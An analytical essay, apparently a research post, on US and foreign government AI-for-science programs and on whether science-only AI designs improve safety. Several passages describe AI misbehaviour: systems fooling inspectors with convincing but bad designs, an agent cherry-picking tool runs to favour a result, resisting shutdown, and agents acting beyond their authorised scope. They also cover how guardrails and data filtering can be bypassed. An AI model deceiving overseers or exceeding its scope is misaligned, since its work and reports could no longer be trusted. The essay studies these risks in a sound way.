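The laboratories were using some of OpenAI's models before anyone signed an agreement. The company had installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at the three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories had also tried its models on problems in their own fields at a one-off event. The number of signed agreements would therefore be a poor measure of how much the laboratories use frontier models.

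### How the laboratories get general models

The platform's main access route is the Model Access Gateway, which offers a menu of models. According to the July video, users can start work once they pick a model and generate a key. The gateway handles the purchasing, so a small team doesn't have to negotiate its own contract. Users can also connect their own tools, and the department is providing some through the Model Context Protocol, the common format for describing tools to models. Biomni and Coscientist also connect a model to tools in this way.

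The national laboratories also have a preview of Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist. Google runs the model and the agents, and the scientists supply the questions.

OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) makes more specific promises. It offers about 2,000 researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That's about $2,000 each, less than the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent for a single paper, so it will pay for everyday coding help rather than long autonomous projects. OpenAI will also provide $3 million of model use for two large projects, one to find better superconductors and the other to map which scientific problems AI can already help solve without new experiments. Selected biologists at the laboratories will get GPT-Rosalind, so the government is renting a science-adapted model as well as general ones.

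Anthropic's case shows how quickly this kind of access can change. The company signed a memorandum in December but was no longer on the mission's list of collaborators by March. In between, it fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of Claude, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of Energy said it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's products, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the restrictions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. It is unclear from the ruling whether the laboratories went back to using Claude.

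Reflection AI, a US company that develops open-weight models, joined the mission in May 2026. It will provide models that the department can adapt to its own data, and will use the department's computers as research projects adopt the models. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* quotes its chief executive, Misha Laskin: "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." That is plainly too strong, since GPT-5's work at Ginkgo and Co-Scientist's liver results both came from closed models. His better argument is that scientists need the whole model to understand and customise it. Reflection hadn't yet released a frontier open-weight model to the public when it made the deal, so its role as the laboratories' "foundational intelligence layer" was still a plan.

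### Genesis-Science-1

The mission's own general-purpose research model is called Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI, another US developer of open-weight models, announced it on 22 July 2026. On 7 August, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a wider program of open models, and Genesis-Science-1 will be the first. The department wants other teams to adapt these models to fields such as fusion and biology.

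Arcee will pay for or otherwise secure the computing power and train the model. The laboratories will supply data, define realistic tasks and check the results. The data could include measurements from large instruments, records of supercomputer simulations and research software. The department will review all of it before release.

Much of the training will take place in what Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) calls scientific workbenches. A workbench recreates a real project, with its code, data, documentation, logs and half-finished results. For example, the model might be given an old simulation program written in Fortran, a set of runs that stopped partway through, and logs that point to different causes. It would have to decide which results to trust, what to run next and whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

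It makes sense to train this, because the agents in Ríos-García and colleagues' study often ignored their own evidence. Workbenches also contain failures missing from published papers. The training's success will depend on how Arcee scores the attempts, because a model could learn to write a convincing report instead of a correct one. Arcee plans to have scientists judge whether the results are sound.

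The finished model will run inside a control system that records every prompt, tool call, code change and dataset. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the model won't have general access to the department's systems. If outsiders can see these records, they can check far more than with most of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined.

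Genesis-Science-1 appears to be a new model rather than an adaptation of an existing one. Arcee says it will do both the pretraining and post-training, and neither announcement names a base model. Arcee has trained large models before, including the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, and could reuse that design. Under the wider program, the department is also asking companies for existing open-weight models that others can adapt.

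Neither announcement gives the share of general text in the training data. The department uses its contributor portal to request scientific text, code and documentation for pretraining, but Arcee may also include other material. There is no good reason yet to call Genesis-Science-1 a science-only model, and neither partner describes it as an attempt to improve safety by leaving knowledge out.

The model also doesn't appear to be available yet. The Department of Energy (2026) gave the first contributors until 28 August to deliver pretraining data and until 14 September to deliver post-training material, and it expects to open new rounds every three months. All claims about how the model will behave are therefore still design goals.

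### Expertise packaged for coding agents

The Department of Energy released Genesis Agent Skills in October 2026. It is a free collection of instructions, workflows and reference material for AI coding tools, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), and covers subjects such as data governance, the monitoring of agents, and systems in which several agents work together. Asking a coding assistant whether a program is safe to run can trigger checks that laboratory experts have written and validated. *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research* reports that ten laboratories contributed, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Brookhaven.

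The skills add expertise to assistants that companies have already built, although that article's title suggests they are new assistants. Using them doesn't require training a model. If a better coding tool comes out, a laboratory can probably move most of the material to it.

More guidance doesn't necessarily produce better work, as *ARIA* found with its materials database. The department should compare coding agents with and without the skills, on tasks that the skills' makers didn't write, and publish the results.

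### The first year's money and results

Figures for the mission's budget range from a few hundred million dollars to more than $5 billion, because they measure different things:

| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | Shared computing, data and model development | Announced December 2025 |
| About $250 million | The first 278 research projects | Allocated July 2026 |
| $159 million | Twelve larger three-year projects | Awarded October 2026 |
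| $2.5 billion | Industry's computing power, model access and other support | Pledged by November 2026 |
| More than $5 billion | Contributions from about 15 federal agencies | Pledged July 2026 |

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports the pledges. They deserve more caution than the awards because much of the industry contribution isn't cash. OpenAI, for instance, is offering researchers up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million. If companies value such offers at list price, the total will be much larger than their actual cost. The total had also grown very quickly, from just over $800 million in July (Department of Energy, 2026).

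The agencies' $5 billion covers much more than energy research. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes plans to train models on veterans' health records and genomes to detect disease earlier, and to use agents to speed up the design and testing of nuclear weapons components.

Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Most have small teams and nine months of funding. The October awards brought the total to 297 and include an AI-assisted digital copy of a fusion device and a system for running particle accelerators. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes these projects as using "Super Intelligence". The government now uses this phrase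 in place of "artificial intelligence", so it does not imply a new kind of model.

It's too early to judge the scientific results. A nine-month project that started in July 2026 won't finish until spring 2027, so after one year the mission's record is mainly awards, shared software and access to models. Its stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Progress toward that goal will be hard to assess unless the department first decides how to measure productivity. Counting papers would be a bad measure because agents can write them quickly.

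### The dispute over diverted funds

Some scientists think the mission is growing at the expense of other research. Almeida (2026), in a blog post for a company that serves grant applicants, claims that nuclear physics programs at the national laboratories lost about a third of their 2026 budgets even though Congress kept overall funding fairly steady. Almeida says the department moved the money to Genesis. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes such reports, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The blog post alone is weak evidence, and settling the matter would require the department's internal budgets from before and after the reported cut.

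For 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's new office of AI and quantum technology and $7.1 billion for its Office of Science, 13% less than in 2026 (FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*). The cut is about $1.1 billion, almost as much as the new office would receive. When the department created that office in November 2025, physicists had already worried that it would take over parts of the Office of Science, Adrian Cho reported in *Science*.

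The administration also asked to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomes the Genesis grants but says they can't replace the foundation's work (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request for the energy department, and a Senate draft would instead allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices.

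The charge that the department has already diverted money remains unproven, but the administration clearly wanted to spend more on AI and less on other science. Even without a direct transfer, that preference changes what scientists propose. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who learned in January that a federal grant program he relied on was ending. He won Genesis money instead, and considers himself fortunate because his laboratory was already using AI to design genomes. A biologist with an equally good project that didn't need AI would not have had that option. AI could therefore narrow the range of scientific topics, as Bisht and colleagues fear, even if the agents work perfectly.

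### Britain, the European Union and China

The UK also relies on a commercial supplier for frontier models. Its government published an *AI for Science Strategy* in November 2025, with up to £137 million in funding. A month later it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind that gives British scientists priority access to Co-Scientist, AlphaEvolve and other systems, which Google controls. The government has also funded data projects whose results will remain useful whichever model scientists use, including OpenBind, which measures how drug-like molecules attach to proteins.

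In the same month as the British strategy, the European Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million from the EU's research budget. RAISE brings together computing power, data, researchers and funding. It has no single base model, so research groups mostly choose their own, and can rent one or adapt an open one.

China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for faster development and use of scientific foundation models. One example is Intern-S1, which the government-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory adapted from Qwen3, a model made by the company Alibaba. The laboratory controls the scientific training.

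| Program | Base | Who controls the model |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis gateway | Several companies' frontier models | The suppliers |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Apparently a new model | Arcee during training, then anyone who runs a copy |
| UK partnership with Google DeepMind | Gemini for Co-Scientist | Google |
| EU's RAISE | No single base | Depends on the research group's choice |
| China's Intern-S1 | Qwen3 | The Shanghai laboratory, then anyone who runs a copy |

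Genesis-Science-1 is the only entry in the table where a government is helping to build a large language model apparently from scratch.

### Why governments rent models and also build them

Speed is the best reason to rent a frontier model rather than build one. A scientist with access to the gateway can use a frontier model the same day, while training data for Genesis-Science-1 was still being collected months after the model was announced. Gil presents the mission as a race with China, which makes waiting for a government-built model look riskier. A supplier also keeps improving its models at its own expense, whereas a government that builds one has to pay for each successor.

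Security is a more complicated reason. Laboratories that design nuclear weapons can't send their data to an ordinary commercial service, and the order requires strict checks on users, data and software. But a government can keep its data on its own computers without owning the model. Venado, for example, is a government computer that runs closed models developed by OpenAI. Open weights don't guarantee security either. As Arcee points out, the institution still has to restrict what the model can do and keep records of its actions.

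Reproducibility is a stronger argument for open weights, especially at national laboratories, where an experiment can last ten years and may need exactly the same model throughout. A laboratory can ensure this by storing a copy of the weights and the surrounding software.

The most convincing case for an independent model comes from June 2026, when Anthropic took its new model Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Export controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and the company saw no other practical way to comply. National laboratories employ many foreign scientists, so a rule like this could suddenly stop a project even if the company were allowed to keep serving American users.

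In both of Anthropic's disputes, the government's own decisions interrupted access, whereas people usually worry that a supplier will raise its prices or withdraw a product. An open-weight model protects a laboratory much better from a company's decisions than from the government's. The Department of Energy could order its laboratories to stop using Genesis-Science-1, as it could with Claude, though university researchers with their own copies could probably keep using the model.

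## What the trend means for science-only designs

Governments and laboratories mostly choose a base model for its usefulness, security and cost. Some AI safety researchers want to restrict scientific AI because they think a system that knows little about people would be worse at deceiving them. If good scientific agents need a general language model, this restriction could sacrifice much of their scientific ability. How much is lost depends on what a design restricts, and the best-known proposals restrict different things.

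### Systems that don't model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for more work on advanced AI that doesn't use human models, although they didn't consider their arguments decisive. They define a human model as any representation of how people think or what they approve of, so a research assistant's model of its user is one example.

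The main argument for science-only designs concerns how people check an AI system's work. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has learned what inspectors like, it may produce a bad design that looks good to them.

Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good (0.45/(0.45 + 0.05)). If the system knows how to make bad designs convincing, inspectors working just as hard might approve 60% of them, and the chance falls to 60% (0.45/(0.45 + 0.30)).

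Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem. Developers who keep adjusting a system until its designs pass inspection will also select for designs that fool them, though more slowly. This requires only repeated attempts and a fallible judge, as with the AI co-mathematician's rewritten proofs, so it could happen even with a system that knew only mathematics.

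They also worry that a bug could reverse the sign of a system's objective, which would be much less harmful if the objective concerned puzzles rather than human welfare. Knowledge of psychology would also help a faulty system hide what it was doing or exploit its operators' mistakes. They add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer or might start to act like an agent, though they think human models make the second problem only slightly more likely.

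In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger describes such a design, called STEM AI. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

Hubinger acknowledges that a very capable STEM AI might still acquire goals that conflict with ours. Even if it reasons only about its assigned problems, it might also create a second model that reasons about other things. For example, it could solve a hard physics problem by writing a learning program, and nothing guarantees that the new program would have the same limits.

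### Scientist AI restricts goals and agency

Despite its name, Scientist AI isn't a science-only design, because it learns from ordinary human text and is supposed to predict what people will do. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and his nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

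Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the latest version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It works in three steps:

1. **Label the data.** Software separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a paper says that a drug shrinks tumours, the system records that particular authors made this claim on a particular date. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts.
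2. **Predict.** A neural network, the Predictor, estimates how probable a statement is, given all of the labelled data. It can also average over several possible explanations that another component suggests.
3. **Release or withhold.** Ordinary code handles searches and tools, and a guardrail decides whether to release each answer.

The guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm. It withholds an answer when:

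log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing an answer would raise the chance of some harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70. People choose the threshold α, and the guardrail would withhold that answer if α were 0.5 and release it if α were 1.

The most important restriction is on training, which never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. This rules out both training on users' approval and reinforcement learning that teaches a system to prefer some futures over others. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training with this restriction is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Roughly, a Predictor would have to mislead people consistently across many questions to cause serious harm. Very few possible Predictors do this, and the training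 does not favour them.

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, though. Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling software must achieve but don't supply an algorithm for it, and labelling all human text correctly sounds extremely hard. The proof also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect given the data, so it doesn't cover hazards that can't be inferred from the data.

An informal critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the design would have the same alignment failures as agents. It also questions the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. This second objection is less pressing for the 2026 version of the design, because its guardrail forecasts the effects of the system's own answers. But that forecasting also makes the system less like a detached observer than its name suggests.

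### The argument from the trend

Someone who has followed the rise of general models in science might reject science-only designs for the following reasons:

1. The best scientific agents run on general language models.
2. Their advantage comes from broad, mostly human-written training data.
3. A science-only system can't get the same advantage another way.
4. Restricting a system to science therefore costs too much.

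The argument barely applies to Scientist AI, which can learn from the same text as a general model. It instead leaves out some kinds of reinforcement learning and preference training. That may be a serious loss, but we can't judge how serious by counting base models.

The first premise is roughly right about what developers have built, if the comparison is with a true science-only design. All 14 of the documented agents counted earlier run on general models. But renting a frontier model is so much cheaper than training a new base model that a university group would choose the general model even if a science-only one could be just as good. Galactica dates from 2022 and had a tiny share of the resources behind today's frontier models, so general models have not yet faced a serious science-only competitor.

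The second premise may be true, but the evidence for it is weak. Even if the base model matters far more than the scaffold, as Bisht and colleagues believe, that doesn't explain what makes a base model good. No published comparison separates the effect of broad data from that of computing power or reinforcement learning. The premise is obviously true for abilities such as reading papers, which no model can learn without text. It is much less clear whether broad text also makes a model better at reasoning about proteins or proofs.

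The third premise is about what is technically possible, and AlphaFold is a counterexample for at least one task. It learned from protein sequences and experimental structures, without any human prose. Proof assistants, simulators and automated laboratories can also produce large amounts of training data that nobody had to write. But skill at many separate tasks may not give a system the ability to plan a project, and no system described here, including AlphaFold, shows that it does.

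If developers take the shortcut of having a general model write the training material for a science-only model, the new model could pick up the general model's habits along with the science. Bisht and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model acquired a systematic tendency from another model after training only on number sequences the other had generated. To rule this out, developers would have to avoid general models' output entirely, which will get harder as agents write more of the scientific literature.

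Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that the safety gained be worth less than the abilities lost. The trend towards general models is evidence only about the abilities lost by restricting a model to science.

### What a science-only system would lose

The losses depend on how strict the design is. A Galactica-style model, trained on papers and code, would keep much of its ability to read and write. A STEM AI trained on abstract problems would lose most of it, and its developers would need substitutes:

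| Lost ability | Possible substitute | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding plain-language requests | A formal specification, or a person who translates the request | Speed, and requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Reading papers | Software that turns published measurements into structured records | Arguments, caveats and results that don't fit the format |
| Writing code | A fixed set of tools, or program search within a formal language | Use of new software, whose manuals are in ordinary language |
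| Inferring intentions | A scientist who sets the goal and reviews the work | Long stretches of unsupervised work |

Reading is the hardest of these to replace. Co-Scientist's hypothesis about phage tails combined published findings. For a system that couldn't read, someone would have had to guess which findings mattered and translate them into data, and choosing the findings is a large part of forming the hypothesis. Reading matters less for other searches. The repeats that Anthropic's agents noticed beside an unusual enzyme were in a database of DNA sequences, so a science-only system might well find such a pattern, but it would still need a way to tell whether biologists had already described it.

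Scientists still make the biggest choices themselves, so losing the ability to infer intentions is less serious than it looks. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid electrolytes, which would replace the liquid in a battery. A program can search for materials that conduct ions well, are stable, or are easy to manufacture, but battery scientists have to decide which of these properties is holding the field back. They decide this before they start the program, so they could also do it with a science-only program.

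The many smaller decisions are a bigger problem. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that people who write down an objective usually leave out something they care about. A chemist who specifies a cheap, stable electrolyte may forget to exclude materials that release a poisonous gas in damp air. A general model might guess that the chemist would object, but a STEM AI would have no reason to. A second scientist could check each specification for such gaps in ten projects a year, but checking ten thousand would be impractical.

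Kumar and Garrabrant note that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who set it, and a research paper contains far more, because its authors are trying to persuade reviewers. A Galactica-style model would therefore learn a fair amount about people, though it would keep many useful abilities. A strict STEM AI would learn much less about people but be much harder to use. Nobody has proposed the system people describe when they cite both the usefulness of the first and the safety of the second.

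### Filtered pretraining

A less drastic option is to remove selected material from a general model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The filter first looked for documents that contained at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed all of these, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

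O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing among the four options should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

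The filtered models also resisted tampering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the missing material. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models held up well for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much computing for a determined attacker. The attacker would also have to find good training material, though, and the dataset and tests that the researchers borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make.

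However, when O'Brien and colleagues put an abstract with the relevant dangerous information before the question, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did. A research agent with a search tool could therefore fill many of the gaps in its knowledge by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same warning about filtered models that can search online. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

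In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) refined the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a useful biology article could stay in the training data without its medical passages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents gave a figure of about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did about as well as unfiltered models in biology and other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. It would be very good news for filtering if this continues, but the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which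 is tiny by frontier standards.

Filtering training data is less effective at removing tendencies than facts. Other studies found that models trained without toxic text weren't reliably harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering succeeds when the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that filtering narrower scientific topics hasn't produced lasting safeguards. It also lists as an open question whether removing one subject can badly damage a model's abilities in another.

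Both experiments removed part of science and kept knowledge of people, the reverse of a science-only design, but they still suggest what to expect from one. A developer could probably remove detailed knowledge of subjects such as persuasion techniques or the methods that laboratories use to monitor AI systems, since much of it comes from a limited set of documents. A general sense of what people want would probably be harder to remove, because it is spread through almost everything people write. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the few French phrases quoted in those documents. If a model can learn some French from so little text, it can probably learn a good deal about people from the text that an imperfect filter misses.

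A stricter filter would also have greater drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists expense, filtering errors and damage to data quality as problems even for ordinary filters. Removing 8% of documents did little harm in *Deep Ignorance*, but removing everything about people would take out most of the web. So filtering is a promising defence against misuse, especially of open-weight models, but it does little to reduce the risk of manipulation or unwanted goals.

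### A restricted model inside a general agent

Another compromise is to let a general agent query a restricted model. Biomni already does this when it runs DiffDock to predict how a drug fits against a protein. DiffDock isn't given the answer the scientist hopes for, so that hope can't influence its prediction. For that one step, this provides the kind of independent check that Kumar and Garrabrant want.

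When a general model uses a science-only model as a tool, the combined system has the general model's risks. The general model chooses the question, receives the output and decides what to do next. If it had a reason to favour a certain compound, it could run DiffDock with 50 slightly different settings and report only the best result. The system also has all of the general model's knowledge of people.

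This reply is mostly right for a system that can act. Bengio and colleagues accept a version of it, since their guarantees cover hidden goals inside the Predictor but not deliberate misuse or an agent that someone builds with the Predictor. A restricted model may be worse at preventing misuse than a general one, because it can't tell whether someone who asks about a toxic compound wants to make a pesticide or poison a neighbour.

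But the restricted model can still be useful as a check if people can access it directly. A scientist who doubts the agent's report could run DiffDock without the agent, or read a log that the agent can't edit. This protects against false scientific claims, but not against an agent that uses a true claim to do harm.

LawZero plans to give the restricted part more power by letting Scientist AI block actions that a general agent proposes. This guardrail can only stop harmful actions that pass through it. If it stops 95% of the harmful actions it checks, but a fifth of all harmful actions bypass it, it stops 76% overall (0.8 × 0.95). Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero launched with $30 million to demonstrate the method, and hopes that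 governments, donors or AI companies will then pay for training on the scale of a frontier model. A guardrail of this kind would therefore add to the cost of the general agent.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI. The inheritance problem will matter more as this work advances, because the safety of the extended system will depend on code and tools that the existing proof doesn't cover.

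### Restricted access to a general model

Developers can also leave the model's knowledge intact and restrict who uses it. OpenAI does this with GPT-Rosalind, which it first offered only to approved business customers in the United States and then opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026.

To use GPT-Rosalind, an organisation must show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, has controls against misuse, and can limit the model to approved staff in a secure environment. Anyone can use OpenAI's connections to more than 50 biological databases and tools with its ordinary models. Restricting the model but not the connections makes sense if the extra biology training is the main source of danger, but less so if ordinary models are catching up with GPT-Rosalind, as some of the later test scores suggest.

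Restricted access makes the model harder for strangers to misuse and requires only some paperwork from approved scientists. It protects much less against a dishonest employee at an approved company or a thief who copies the model. It also doesn't make the model less likely to flatter its users, exploit flaws in how it is scored or pursue an unwanted goal, because approved scientists receive the same model that a malicious one would.

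Access rules also stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, as Arcee plans to do with Genesis-Science-1. Filtering is more useful in that case because its effects remain in every copy. For a model that its developer keeps private, O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining filtering with access rules. The developer would filter out dangerous knowledge during training, store it in a separate database, and connect the model to that database only for trusted users. The weakness they found in filtered models, which is that the models can readily use any text they receive, would then be an advantage. This seems the most practical of the intermediate designs for biology, though it still defends only against misuse by people, not against the model itself.

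### Whether the safety is worth the cost

The case for science-only designs, despite their disadvantages, rests on how bad the worst outcomes could be. Bengio told TIME that a cure for cancer wouldn't be worth having if another version of the same AI might go rogue and kill billions of people with biological weapons (TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). When he said this in June 2025, almost all the evidence of AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown came from contrived experiments. In 2026, general agents acted outside their authorised scope in several real incidents. These incidents support limiting an AI's agency more directly than they support limiting its knowledge of people.

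How much capability to give up for the safety of a science-only design should depend on what the system can do. A chemist who uses today's models to plan a synthesis and checks each step runs little risk of a catastrophe, and would lose a lot by switching to a model that can't read. The decision is much harder for a company building a system that outperforms every human scientist and works for months unsupervised. That system's work would be difficult to inspect anyway, and harder still if the system had learned how to impress the inspectors.

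Hubinger thinks a STEM AI could be valuable enough to justify its limits, because it might bring greater economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI by solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology. This hope was reasonable in 2020, and AlphaFold has since made it more plausible. But protein structure prediction had a public archive of known structures and a clear measure of accuracy, and many important problems have neither.

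He also raises what may be the best objection to his own proposal, which is that a STEM AI couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. It could speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without making anyone better at controlling it. Scientist AI avoids this objection because it learns about people, and LawZero expects it to help with safety research. But it loses the protection of not knowing about people and has to rely on its training never rewarding manipulation.

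Restricting a system also reduces only the danger from that system. If one company builds a science-only model while its competitors keep building general agents, the company gives up some usefulness and most of the danger remains. Restriction is therefore much more attractive as a rule for every developer than as a choice for one. This objection is weaker against a guardrail like LawZero's, which a company could add to the general agents it already runs.

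Kumar and Garrabrant argue that developers should decide early whether a system will model people, and then either do it very well or avoid it. That seems sensible, because a partial restriction could make the system much less useful and still leave it knowing enough about people to mislead its inspectors. Developers of scientific agents have mostly made this choice by default, because they start from general language models, which come with knowledge of people.
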